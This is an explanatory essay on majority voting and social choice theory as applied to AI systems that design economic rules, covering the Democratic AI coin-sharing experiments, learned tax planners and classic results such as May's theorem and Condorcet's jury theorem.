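# Majority Voting and Social Choice Theory as a Guide for AI-Designed Institutions

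## What it means to let a majority choose rules designed by AI

Researchers can train an AI system to design a rule for a group, such as a scheme for sharing a common fund, and measure its success by the group's votes. Whether that measure is sensible depends on what a majority vote reveals about a group. Mathematicians, economists and philosophers have worked on that question since the eighteenth century, in what is now called social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual views into one decision.

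*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes a four-player game run with several thousand paid participants. In one version, one player receives 10 coins every round and the other three receive 4 each. Each player privately decides how many coins to put into a common fund and keeps the rest. The fund grows by 60 percent, and a rule then divides it among the four. The group plays ten rounds under each of two rules, one of which comes from an AI system, and each player then votes for the rule they would rather play again for money.

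Suppose all four players contribute all their coins. The fund holds 22 coins, which grow to 35.2. An equal split gives each player 8.8 coins, which is more than double what a 4-coin player started with but less than the 10-coin player put in. A rule that instead pays each player 1.6 times their contribution gives the 10-coin player 16 coins and the others 6.4 each. Three of the four players do better under the equal split, so on these numbers it should win by three votes to one.

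But people do not keep contributing all their coins. Under an equal split, each contributed coin grows to 1.6 coins, of which the giver gets back a quarter, or 0.4 coins. Contributing a coin therefore costs the giver 0.6 coins, whatever the others do. Suppose all four players start with 10 coins. If they all contribute everything, each ends the round with 16, compared with 10 if nobody contributes. But if one player contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything, that player ends with 22 and the others with 12 each. Economists call this a social dilemma: everyone gains if all contribute, yet each person gains by holding back. It arises in this game whenever the growth factor is above 1 and below the number of players. Koster and colleagues saw contributions fall from round to round under the equal split, as earlier experimenters had. Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues (2025)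 point out in *Deep mechanism design* that fisheries have a similar structure, since everyone benefits if all limit their catch, but each boat benefits from taking more.

People who vote on a rule are also voting on the behavior it brings about, so the dilemma over contributing can reverse a vote. In the group with unequal coins, three of the four players favored the equal split when everyone contributed. If the 10-coin player stops contributing under that rule while the others carry on, the fund holds 12 coins, grows to 19.2, and pays 4.8 to each player. Under the proportional rule, where holding back has no advantage, the 4-coin players would get 6.4 each, and the 10-coin player would end up with 16 coins rather than 14.8. All four would now vote against the equal split, even though nobody's taste in sharing rules has changed.

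### The basic vocabulary

Let the same group consider three rules: the equal split, the proportional return and the AI system's rule. Two of the 4-coin players like the AI rule best, then the equal split, then the proportional return. The remaining 4-coin player puts the equal split first, the AI rule second and the proportional return last. The 10-coin player likes the proportional return best, then the AI rule, then the equal split. (These preferences are invented.)

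| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Institution, or mechanism | A rule that turns what the members of a group do into what each of them gets | "Divide the fund equally" |
| Designer | The person or AI system that proposes an institution | The AI system behind one of the three rules |
| Option | Anything the group could choose | The proportional return |
| Individual ranking | One voter's order of the options, from best to worst | The 10-coin player: proportional return, AI rule, equal split |
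| Head-to-head vote | A vote between two options only | AI rule against equal split: three votes to one |
| Majority margin | The share of voters who prefer one option to another, minus the share who prefer the reverse | 75 percent minus 25 percent, or 50 points |
| Condorcet winner | An option that beats every other option head to head | The AI rule, which beats each of the others three to one |

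The AI rule is the Condorcet winner even though only half the group ranks it first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* also uses the term for an option that ties with some of its rivals.

Economists call the designer a "principal" or "social planner", and they call the planner's work mechanism design. Its standard difficulty is that the planner cannot see what people want and has to work through rules to which they respond. Tacchetti and colleagues illustrate this with a sealed-bid auction, where changing only the payment rule changes the best way to bid. If the winner pays the winning bid, buyers have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. If the winner pays the second-highest bid, a rational buyer does best by bidding what the item is worth to them.

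### Why someone has to combine the views

The four players could agree on all the arithmetic above and still disagree about which rule is right. One may think a common fund belongs equally to everyone. Another may think people should get back what they put in. A third may think someone who gives 4 coins out of 4 deserves as much as someone who gives 10 out of 10. Each position has serious philosophical defenders, but the group can use only one rule at a time.

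Somebody therefore has to get from four views to one decision. Social choice theorists call any method of doing so an aggregation rule, which is a function that turns everyone's votes into a result. The definition includes dictatorship, the rule under which one fixed person's view always prevails. A person who imposes a favorite scheme is thus also using an aggregation rule, one that gives no weight to anyone else's view.

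Developers of language models face the same problem on a larger scale. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they commonly ask people to choose between pairs of a model's answers and then fit a single score to the choices. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) observes that this treats conflicting choices as noisy measurements of one shared opinion. Where people actually disagree, the score sets a trade-off between their values, whether or not the developers intended it. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) urges developers to choose that trade-off openly and to draw on voting theory in doing so. The survey *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) argues for this on the grounds that the disagreement is irreducible, so there is no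 single true preference that better data could uncover.

Combining votes is also only one of the choices involved. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2020) separates standing, which is whose views count and therefore who votes; measurement, which is how to find out what those people think; and aggregation, which is how to combine their answers. Baum illustrates standing with a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers, who may like to go fast while everyone else lives with the pollution. In the fund game, the four players have standing, and measurement consists of letting them play under both rules before they vote. They might well have voted differently if they had only read a description of the two rules.

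The choice of voting method can also determine which option wins. Conitzer and colleagues give an example in which three well-known methods, applied to the same 23 ballots ranking three options, produce three different winners.

### A short history

Two French contemporaries, Jean-Charles de Borda and Nicolas de Condorcet, started the modern debate. Borda, who wrote on the subject in 1781, favored a points system in which an option earns more points the higher a voter ranks it. Condorcet favored head-to-head majority votes and gave a reason to trust them in a 1785 essay. If each member of a jury is more likely to be right than wrong, and they judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. But he also found that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. According to the Stanford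 Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ramon Llull had already proposed pairwise majority voting in the Middle Ages, and Nicolas Cusanus a variant of Borda's count. Charles Dodgson, better known as Lewis Carroll, rediscovered some of these ideas in the nineteenth century.

These writers all studied the properties of particular voting procedures. In 1951, the American economist Kenneth Arrow instead started with properties that people might require of a procedure and asked which procedures have them, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* recounts. He proved that, with three or more options, only a dictatorship satisfies a short list of mild-looking conditions. Some readers took this as proof that popular rule is incoherent, but Amartya Sen and others concluded that rankings carry too little information and that a good social decision also needs facts about how well off people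 are. Most researchers in the field now ask which of the conditions are worth giving up.

Voting theory entered the ethics of AI in about 2017. Position papers by Greene and co-authors in 2016 and by Conitzer and co-authors in 2017 had suggested that machines might settle moral questions by combining people's judgments. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2018) built a system that did this in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*. Their data came from the Moral Machine website, where 1.3 million people had made about 18 million choices between the possible outcomes of unavoidable car accidents. The system learns a model of each voter's preferences, merges the models into one, and applies a voting rule to the options in each new dilemma. In a paper accepted in September 2017, Baum remarked that writers who wanted machines to learn their ethics from society had hardly discussed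 how to combine society's views. The field's main focus has since shifted from cars to language models.

### Three jobs for a majority vote

People can use a majority vote in three ways when building an AI system, and evidence that it works in one of them does not show that it works in the others.

A majority can choose between finished designs, as the players in the fund game do. This is the most familiar use of majority voting, in which voters who have lived under both sets of rules say which they prefer. In the version that Koster and colleagues ran, each rule's share of the votes set its odds of returning for the final rounds, so a rule with three of the four votes had a 75 percent chance rather than a certain win. With two options and those odds, a player could gain nothing by voting against their own preference.

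A vote can also serve as a training target. Koster's team used it this way too, training the AI system to propose rules that would win as many votes as possible. Live elections would have been too slow and costly, so the votes came from simulated voters, models that imitate how people play and vote. Training on votes affects which designs are produced at all, and the eventual human voters never see the drafts that training discards. It also matters much more whether the vote is a good measure, because the designer is actively searching for whatever raises it.

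The third job is to settle the values that an AI system should follow, as the Moral Machine data did for an imagined car. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) identify opportunities for collective decisions throughout a system's development, starting with whether to build it and continuing through the choice of data, labels and training objective. These voters often judge principles, or consequences they have to imagine, whereas the players in the fund game had already played ten rounds under each rule. The outcome may also govern many people who had no vote.

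### Votes first or principles first

Koster and the philosopher Iason Gabriel both worked at the AI company DeepMind when they wrote. Both worry that a few technologists will impose their values on everyone else, but they draw different conclusions from this.

Koster and colleagues see this worry as a reason to let people vote. People disagree about what is fair, and so do economists and political scientists. AI researchers are a small and unrepresentative group, and if they build in the values they find reasonable, they pass on their own biases. If the AI designer instead learns to win votes, researchers don't have to choose those values, and societies already use voting to elect representatives and decide policy. The team concedes that a majority may use such a method against a minority. They think the danger is smaller in their game, where the poorer players outnumber the richer one, and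 they suggest building protections for minorities into the training objective, much as laws protect minorities now. They also present the method as a way to research policies, with elected people still deciding what to put into practice.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that people should first agree on principles they can accept as fair despite their other disagreements. Drawing on the political philosopher John Rawls, he reasons that even someone who had found the true moral theory could not expect to convince everyone else through evidence and reason, because reasonable people hold different views about how to live. Building that theory into a powerful technology would then amount to domination.

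Gabriel considers raw preferences a poor basis for such principles. People sometimes want things that harm them. They also have preferences about how others should live, some of them malicious. People who have had little all their lives may have learned to ask for little. Adding up preferences keeps these faults, and maximizing the total ignores how benefits are distributed.

Gabriel describes three routes to fair principles. One is to look for an overlapping consensus, a set of principles that people endorse for different reasons. Human rights are the leading candidate, since religious and secular traditions both support them. He warns that agreement on a word like "fairness" can hide deep disagreement about what it requires. Another route, Rawls's veil of ignorance, is to ask what people would choose if they did not know their own beliefs or their place in society. In the fund game, a player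 who knows they hold 4 coins can back whatever rule favors the three 4-coin players, but if they did not know which seat they would get, they would also have to consider how the rule looks from the 10-coin seat.

The remaining route is social choice itself, so Gabriel does not oppose voting. He doubts that a machine could add up everyone's preferences in real time and get a coherent result, but he is more favorable to people voting on principles after public discussion. A majority vote lets more people live under rules they have endorsed, counts each person once, and can give a decision a legitimacy that good reasons alone do not provide.

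Most of the disagreement, then, is about order and what goes on the ballot. But Koster's side claims too much for the vote, which can relieve researchers of choosing the sharing rule but not of choosing the voters, the rival rules and the method of counting. Baum argues that nobody can hand those choices to the process they set up. Tacchetti and colleagues, several of whom worked on the original experiment, accept that researchers must decide which groups to sample and how to combine their preferences. Gabriel's approach faces the same difficulty in choosing principles. If people are to endorse the principles by voting, they need a voting procedure, and he grants that the paradoxes of social choice may return there and threaten a regress. Real electorates have also had to start with an existing set of voters. Baum notes that women in the United States first got the vote because men voted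 to give it to them.

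## Training an AI to design rules that win a vote

Koster and colleagues recruited voters in the United Kingdom and the United States through two crowdsourcing sites. The voters played in live groups of four for a bonus that depended on the coins they earned. The first three of the study's four experiments had 4,776 participants.

Each group has one "head" player, who receives 10 coins every round, and three "tail" players, who all receive the same amount, either 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins. A session begins with ten practice rounds under an equal split, so that players can see how the fund works and why someone might hold back coins. Players then complete ten rounds under each of two rules, vote, and play four final rounds. On screen, each rule appears as a referee, A or B, who adjusts an equal split of the fund. Nobody tells the players how either referee decides or that one is an AI system,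 so they have to judge the rules by their results.

### Three standard rules

The team took three rival rules from political philosophy. "Strict egalitarian" is their name for the equal split, and "libertarian" is their name for paying each player 1.6 times their own contribution. "Liberal egalitarian" rests on the idea that people should answer for their choices but not for their starting position, so it pays players according to the fraction of their coins that they contribute. Let c be a player's contribution, e the coins that player received at the start of the round, C the group's total contribution, and P the sum of the four players' fractions c/e. The payouts are:

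- strict egalitarian: 1.6 × C / 4
- libertarian: 1.6 × c
- liberal egalitarian: 1.6 × C × (c/e) / P

In an example round, the head player has 10 coins and the three tail players have 4 each. The head player contributes 5, two tail players contribute all 4, and the third contributes 2. The fund of 15 coins grows to 24. The table shows each player's payout, followed in parentheses by the payout plus the coins they kept.

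| Player | Strict egalitarian | Libertarian | Liberal egalitarian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head player, gives 5 of 10 | 6 (11) | 8 (13) | 4 (9) |
| Two tail players, each give 4 of 4 | 6 (6) | 6.4 (6.4) | 8 (8) |
| Third tail player, gives 2 of 4 | 6 (8) | 3.2 (5.2) | 4 (6) |

Under the strict egalitarian rule, the tail player who held back finishes ahead of the two who gave everything. The libertarian rule reverses that, but it leaves the head player with more than twice as much as anyone else. The liberal egalitarian rule treats half of 10 coins as equal to half of 4, so the head player and the third tail player get the same payout, which leaves the head player with less than they started with. Even if all three tail players contribute everything, the head player ends with 8.8 coins by doing the same and 10 by contributing nothing.

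Real players responded to these incentives. In the first experiment, with 756 people, contributions rose over the ten rounds under the libertarian rule but fell under the equal split. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players quickly learned to contribute. The head player's contributions stayed flat, and were lower the poorer the other three players were. A designer can therefore lose votes with a rule that lets people free-ride, produces very unequal results, or takes so much from the richest player that there is little left to share.

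### From recorded play to a trained designer

The team trained a neural network to imitate a single player, using records of 4,809 ten-round pilot games played under various rules and starting amounts. Each round, the network receives the four players' starting coins, latest contributions and payouts, and it outputs a probability for each contribution from 0 to 10 coins. Its memory lets its predictions depend on what happened earlier in the game. Four copies of the network make up a simulated group.

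The simulated players also need a way to vote. In the pilots, the best predictor of a person's vote was their relative payout, meaning what the fund paid them divided by the coins they started with. Let R be the sum of a player's relative payouts over the ten rounds under a given rule. The player then votes for rule A over rule B with probability

p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−1.4 × (R_A − R_B)))

This formula, in which e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), is a logistic function, which turns any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose a player who receives 4 coins each round would earn 4 more coins in total over the ten rounds under rule A than under rule B. The two sums differ by 1, and the player votes for A with a probability of 80 percent. For the head player, the same 4 coins make a difference of only 0.4, and the probability is 64 percent. The number 1.4 sets how sharply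 votes respond to money, and the team got similar rules from a wide range of values.

The formula leaves out the coins a player kept and what happened to everyone else. *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), the preprint of the study, reports that models predicting votes from the other players' payouts and from the inequality within the group fitted less well. So these voters seem to have judged the rules mostly by how they themselves had fared.

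A vote needs two candidates, so the AI designer needed a rival rule to train against. The researchers built a family of rules with two parameters. One sets how far a player's payout depends on their own contribution rather than other people's, and the other sets whether contributions are measured in coins or as a fraction of what the player started with. Each of the three standard rules corresponds to particular values of these parameters. The researchers then ran a round-robin tournament among rules from the family, with simulated voters. The liberal egalitarian rule won, and they found no Condorcet cycles, so they could use it as the single strongest opponent.

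The designer is a second neural network. It receives each player's starting coins, contribution and fraction contributed for the current round, and outputs four positive shares, adding up to 1, that divide the fund. At each training step, the computer plays 512 ten-round games under the designer's current rule and 512 under the liberal egalitarian rule. It pairs the games and calculates how the 2,048 simulated players would vote. It then adjusts the designer slightly to raise the expected number of votes for the designer's rule, and repeats this 10,000 times.

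Finding that direction takes some care, because a change in the shares affects votes by two routes. It changes what players receive, which feeds straight into the voting formula, and ordinary calculus gives the size of that effect. It also changes what players contribute in later rounds. Contributions come in whole coins, so calculus does not apply to them directly. The team handled both routes with a version of the policy gradient, a standard tool of reinforcement learning. Instead of J, the expected votes per game, the computer differentiates

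S = J + stop(J) × Σ log p(stop(c))

where the sum runs over all four players and rounds 2 to 10, p(c) is the probability that a simulated player makes the contribution c, and "stop" marks a quantity to treat as a constant. The first term covers the direct route. The second pushes the designer toward payouts that make people more likely to contribute in the ways that went with high vote totals. Round 1 drops out because players make their first contributions before the rule has paid them anything.

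After training, the researchers froze the network and tested it on new people. They added the new games to their data, retrained the simulated players, and repeated the process until they had the rule they report, here called the AI rule.

### How people voted

| Rival to the AI rule | Votes cast | Share for the AI rule |
|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 776 | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 740 | 60.8% |
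| Liberal egalitarian | 1,744 | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on rational players | 736 | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 244 | 62.4% |

These results are all unlikely to be due to chance, even allowing for the tendency of people who shared a game to vote alike. But the 54.5 percent average against the liberal egalitarian rule covers very different groups. The AI rule won 64.5 percent of votes where everyone had 10 coins and 54.5 percent where the tail players had 6 or 8. In the most unequal groups it won 47.4 percent, which is indistinguishable from a tie. The overall lead would have been smaller if the study had included more of those groups. The AI rule may have had little room to do better in them, though, because Koster and colleagues found in simulation that the liberal egalitarian rule is already optimal when the tail players have 2 coins each. The AI rule beat the other two standard rules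 at every level of inequality.

The comparison with rational players tested whether the human data mattered. Economists often assume that people do whatever earns them the most. If that were accurate here, a designer could train on players built from that assumption and skip the pilots. The team built players who change their contribution each round in whichever direction would raise their own immediate return if nobody else changed theirs. These players voted by the same formula as the others, and the designer was otherwise identical.

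In unequal groups, the resulting rule paid mainly the tail players, who held three of the four votes, and neglected the head player. But real head players soon stopped contributing, the fund shrank, and everyone lost out, including the tail players. The rule was less popular than the AI rule even in the most unequal groups, and the two tied where everyone started with 10 coins. Both rules were designed to win votes, so this one failed because its design relied on wrong assumptions about how people would behave. However, the experiment covers only one simple, short-sighted kind of rational player, and a better model of self-interest might have predicted that the head player would quit.

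In the last experiment, the researchers recruited 61 former players to take the designer's place as referees, trained them for about an hour on simulated groups, and paid them £2 for every vote they won. New players who started with 10, 4, 4 and 4 coins then tried both a human referee and the AI rule. The human referees lost the vote, even though they could take into account who had contributed what in earlier rounds and the AI rule could not. They were reluctant to give the head player payouts as low as the AI rule did, and they gave tail players too little credit for contributing a large share of their few coins.

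### What the AI rule does

The researchers deliberately gave the network no memory, so the rule's payouts depend only on the current round's contributions. This let them plot how the rule divides the fund for every combination of head and tail contributions. The rule is close to the liberal egalitarian one, which pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but it returns almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half.

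Koster and colleagues conclude that people facing a social dilemma prefer rules that punish free riders. The votes fit that conclusion, but players might also have liked the AI rule because it taught everyone to contribute sooner. They had only ten rounds to work out each rule, and a steep penalty is easy to notice. Tacchetti and colleagues suggest something similar for the groups in which everyone started with 10 coins. In those groups, the AI rule paid generous players more than the libertarian rule did, presumably so that people would learn the best strategy faster. If players liked the AI rule for that reason, those who already understood the game might care less for the penalty. We can't tell from the study which explanation is right, because nobody voted after a longer game or after reading a description of the rules. The team lists the effect of reading a description as an open question,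 and also wonders whether people would trust a rule less if they knew that an AI system had designed it.

### Vote share and elections won

The designer's target and the reported results are both based on individual votes, rather than on the number of groups in which a majority preferred the AI rule. These two measures can favor different rules. Suppose 100 groups of four players choose between rules P and Q. In 60 groups P wins by three votes to one, and in the other 40 all four players vote for Q. Rule Q then has 60 + 160 = 220 of the 400 votes, or 55 percent, but P has won 60 of the 100 elections. So the AI rule could, in principle, have won 54.5 percent of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule and still lost in most groups.

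The two targets also reward different designs. Every vote counts equally towards vote share, but a designer that aims to win elections gains nothing from a fourth vote once a rule has three, so it can disregard the head player's opinion as long as that player keeps contributing.

Vote share does match the vote-weighted lottery that picked the rule for the final rounds. In the example, Q would return in 55 percent of groups on average under the lottery, compared with 40 percent under simple majority rule.

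The team does not claim that its results support "AI government", meaning machines making policy on their own. The experiment would be weak evidence for that, because the participants chose between two ways of dividing a few coins, had no history together and would never meet again.

### Training without a fixed rival

Koster's team relied on a strong rival to train against and on data about how people behave under good rules. A designer facing a new problem may not have either. Tacchetti and colleagues see a paradox in relying on this data, because researchers need accurate simulated people to find a good rule, but they need the good rule to observe how people behave under it.

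*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022) avoids both problems by starting from scratch and improving in small steps. In the first cycle, groups of four play the same game twice under the same random rule, then vote for whichever game they preferred. Because the rule doesn't change, the two games differ only in how people happened to play, and those differences are enough to show what sort of game people like. The researchers train simulated players and voters on this data, and the designer then competes against copies of itself for the simulated voters' votes. New people play under the improved rule, and the cycle repeats.

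The voting model rests on fewer assumptions than the earlier one, which used a formula based on each player's own relative payout. The new model takes in everything that happened to all four players over ten rounds and learns from the data which parts predict votes, so it could pick up voters' concern for others in the group, if they had any.

The process took seven cycles, involved 1,656 people and cost about $40,000. In simulation, each new version beat the earlier ones, but by shrinking margins until the gains stopped. Simulated players from earlier cycles grew steadily worse at predicting how people behaved under later rules, which supports the concern about outdated data. The rule also became harsher on free riders. In groups where the tail players had 8 coins and contributed only 2, a head player who contributed nothing received about 17 percent of the fund under the fourth version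 and 6.1 percent under the seventh.

In the final test, the rule won 54.3 percent of votes against the liberal egalitarian rule, which it had not been trained against. The original AI rule won almost exactly the same share but took about four times as many games to train. The evidence that people preferred the new rule is weaker, however, because a lead this large would occur just under 6 percent of the time if voters were indifferent, which misses the usual 5 percent cutoff. Two designers with different starting points and models of voting arrived at similar rules, which is a stronger reason to take the result seriously.

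The method requires real people to live under each unfinished version of the rules, which did little harm in the original study's game about coins. Balaguer and colleagues say their approach is suitable only where such experiments are safe. They suggest that a real application might restrict the possible rules in advance or begin with a rule that has already done well in simulation.

### Maximizing a formula instead

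An older line of work does not use voting. In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained a tax planner to maximize a mathematical measure of social welfare. Their simulated economy has four or ten inhabitants, who gather wood and stone, trade them and build houses. Some earn more for building than others, and the inhabitants end up specializing. At the start of each simulated year, the planner sets a tax rate for every income bracket, and the revenue is divided equally among the inhabitants. The inhabitants learn by trial and error to get the most income for the least work, while the planner learns which taxes score highest on the welfare measure.

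The benchmark was a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez that calculates ideal tax rates from the spread of incomes and how strongly people's earnings react to tax. In a very simple economy that met Saez's assumptions, the planner arrived at nearly the same rates. In a more complex economy with four inhabitants, it outperformed the Saez rates by 8 percent on a measure of welfare that gives more weight to people with low incomes, and by 12 percent on equality multiplied by productivity. With ten inhabitants, the gains were 2 and 8.6 percent. An earlier version, *The AI Economist* (2020), reported equality 47 percent higher and productivity 11 percent lower than in an economy without taxes. The planner made its gains even though high earners learned to avoid tax by shifting income between years so that more of it fell into low brackets.

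A formula has advantages over a vote. Anyone can read it and object to it, it can protect people who would be outvoted, and a computer can evaluate it millions of times without asking anyone. But somebody has to choose the formula, and that choice affects which policy scores best. Zheng and colleagues found that the Saez rates always scored higher than a stylized version of US federal income tax on the measure weighted toward low incomes, but that the federal rates often scored higher on equality times productivity.

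A formula's best solution can also be one that people would reject, and nothing in the formula would show this. Tacchetti and colleagues point out that the original planner taxed every income level at more than 50 percent and charged people on lower incomes up to 80 percent, which few electorates would accept. Nothing steered the planner away from such rates, because nobody in the simulation could vote against them. Because its taxpayers were all rational, the planner could also fail in the same way as the rational-player rule in the coin game. Zheng and colleagues say their results are not ready for use as real policy.

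### Learned planners since 2022

Most planners built since then optimize for a stated goal, as the AI Economist did, and few of their designers have asked people to vote on the results. McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning*, trained a planner that recommends who in a group should be connected to whom. By the end of the game, people in groups with the planner cooperated 77.7 percent of the time, compared with 42.8 percent in groups with fixed connections. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning*, built a planner that infers people's hidden traits, such as skills and tastes, from their behavior, so that it needs fewer trials to raise the group's total welfare. They tested it only on simulated agents.

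Other planners are language models. *TaxAgent* (2025) describes one whose taxes gave the best social outcome of the four tax systems tested, ahead of the Saez rates.

*LLM Economist* (Karten, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a small language model to simulate up to 100 workers, each with a biography and an income drawn from US census data. The planner is the same model with a different prompt. It receives the tax schedules that have produced the most welfare so far and proposes changes, without any retraining. Its taxes raised simulated welfare by 93 percent over the US federal schedule, while a systematic search for the best rates, starting from the planner's solution, raised it by 114 percent.

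Karten and colleagues also let the workers elect their planner by majority vote every simulated year, with candidates writing their own platforms. In a society of three, two workers kept electing each other and left the third about 25 percent worse off. With 100 workers, the planner changed almost every year, and welfare jumped when a good schedule came in and drifted when a poor one did. These are individual runs with language models as the voters, so they illustrate possible effects of elections on a planner but don't show how often those effects would occur among people.

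*Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), a sequel by members of the original team, is the most informative study on votes and formulas. In it, groups of four shared a common pool of 200 units. Each round, a planner handed out units from the pool and the players decided how many to return. Returned units grew by 40 percent, but the pool could never exceed 200, and the game ended if it was empty. The researchers trained the planner on simulated players to maximize the total that people kept for themselves over the whole game. With real people, it produced about 150 percent more than the best of three simple rules, with much less inequality.

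The planner tended to share equally when the pool was full. When the pool was low, it cut off players who returned little, but only for a few rounds. The team condensed this into a rule that people could understand, which mixes an equal share with a share proportional to what each player last returned. The equal share has a weight of (pool/200)^22, so everyone gets the same at 200 units, but the weight falls to about a third at 190 and about a tenth at 180. Oin, Zou and Wang (2026), in *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games*, took the same approach to networks of overlapping pools. They too could replace their learned planner with a simpler mixture of equal and proportional shares that did nearly as well, although only in simulation.

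Koster's team then trained a second planner on the enlarged data and compared it with the simple rule. Players earned more in total under the planner, but they rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and they were more willing to play under it again. A designer that maximizes income can thus choose a rule that people like less than a lower-earning one.

It is harder to say why players liked the AI planner less. The simple rule produced more equal incomes, but it also came with a clear explanation, whereas players under the AI planner learned only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Each group also rated only the rule it had just played under, so nobody compared the two directly. A vote between the two rules by people who had tried both and received equally good explanations would have been a better test.

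## What a majority vote between two options shows

Suppose a group votes three to one for an AI system's rule over an equal split. People might accept the result for two different reasons. They may think a majority vote is the fair way to settle a disagreement, whoever is right. Or they may think three people are less likely to be mistaken than one, so the AI system's rule is probably better. Theorems support both reasons, but they make different assumptions about the voters.

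### Majority rule as a fair procedure

With two options and no abstentions, four people can cast their votes in 16 ways. A voting rule assigns a result to each of the 16: a win for option A, a win for option B, or a tie. There are 3^16 ways of doing this, so even four people have about 43 million possible voting rules. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that majority rule is the only one that meets four conditions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out:

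- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
- Anonymity: if two voters exchange ballots, the result stays the same.
- Neutrality: if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- Positive responsiveness: if some voters move to an option and nobody leaves it, the result cannot turn against that option, and a tie becomes a win for it.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes for each option can matter. Suppose the four voters split two against two. If they all switch sides, the count is unchanged, so the result must stay the same, but neutrality requires it to reverse. A tie is the only result that stays the same when reversed, so an even split must be a tie. If one voter then moves to A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, and a fourth vote for A cannot undo that. The same reasoning makes B the winner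 when B has three or four votes.

An odd-sized group has no even split to start from. Suppose that in a group of five voters, A could win or tie with two votes. By positive responsiveness, A would then win with three. But if everyone switched sides, A would go from three votes to two, and by neutrality the result would reverse, so A would lose with two. This contradicts the supposition. A therefore loses with two votes and, by neutrality, wins with three.

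Some groups use rules that break these conditions. Giving players in the fund game one vote per coin would violate anonymity. In a group that starts with 10, 2, 2 and 2 coins, the head player would hold 10 of the 16 votes and decide everything. Requiring two-thirds of voters to agree before a new rule replaces an old one violates neutrality. Among 100 voters, a new rule would lose with 60 votes, but the same rule would survive with only 34 if it were already in place. People sometimes want a rule to favor one option, as with the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial.

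If a group instead requires a two-thirds majority for either option, votes of 50 to 50 and 51 to 49 are both ties, so positive responsiveness fails. A group that adopts only what everyone agrees on gets no result from a vote of three to one, which is why May needed universal domain.

May's theorem covers only voting rules that take each voter's preference between the two options and return a winner or a tie. The vote-weighted lottery in the fund game treats the players alike, treats the two rules alike and raises a rule's chances with each extra vote, but it falls outside May's framework because it returns odds. If voters could also rate the options, several other methods would satisfy similar conditions.

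May's conditions also take the voters and the two options as given, so someone could put a weak rival on the ballot against the AI-designed rule without violating them. A fair vote between two rules therefore supports choosing the winner over that one rival, among those voters, but not over rules that nobody proposed.

### The best odds for someone who could be on either side

May's theorem doesn't show what a voter gains from majority rule, but work by the political scientists Douglas Rae and Michael Taylor does. They give a voter 1 point if the group's decision matches their vote and 0 if it doesn't, and assume that everyone is equally likely to prefer either option. Majority rule then gives each person the highest expected score of any voting rule.

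Suppose three people vote between two options, and each is equally likely to prefer either one, independently of the others. Under majority rule, each voter gets their way 75 percent of the time, because they lose only when both of the others disagree with them. If the group picks a dictator by lot, the figure is 67 percent. If any change needs unanimous support, it is 62.5 percent, because a voter who likes the status quo always wins, but one who wants change needs both of the others to agree. No rule can do better on average than majority rule, because majority rule puts the larger number of people on the winning side in every vote.

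The advantage shrinks as groups grow, because one vote is less likely to decide the outcome. With 101 voters, each gets their way about 54 percent of the time.

The Rae–Taylor argument for majority rule depends on voters not knowing which side they will be on. In an unequal group, the head player already knows. The three tail players have the same number of coins and will often want the same thing, so the head player can expect to lose to them repeatedly. The Rae–Taylor result gives that player no reason to accept majority rule, though it might have persuaded them before anyone handed out the coins. It also counts every win as equally valuable, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that weighted votes produce the highest total benefit when some voters have more at stake than others.

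### When a majority is more likely to be right

Condorcet's jury theorem concerns questions that have a correct answer regardless of how anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) treats the existence of such an answer as the approach's central philosophical commitment. "Under which rule will we earn more?" has one once it is clear who "we" are, but "Which rule divides the fund more fairly?" may not.

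Suppose an odd number of voters, n, each have the same chance p of being right, and their errors are independent. The chance that the majority is right is

P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), adding up over every k from (n + 1)/2 to n

Here k is the number of voters who are right, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k voters out of n. Suppose three voters are each right 60 percent of the time. There are three ways for exactly two of them to be right, each with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144, and all three are right with probability 0.216, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. The table gives this probability for other cases.

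| Number of voters | Each right 40% of the time | Each right 51% of the time | Each right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 51% | 60% |
| 3 | 35.2% | 51.5% | 64.8% |
| 11 | 24.7% | 52.7% | 75.3% |
| 101 | 2.1% | 58.0% | 97.9% |

Adding two voters to an odd-sized group can change the result only if the group was divided by a single vote and both newcomers join the losing side. When each voter is right 60 percent of the time, the newcomers are one and a half times as likely to correct a wrong majority as to overturn a right one. At 40 percent the ratio is reversed, so each additional pair makes the group less likely to be right.

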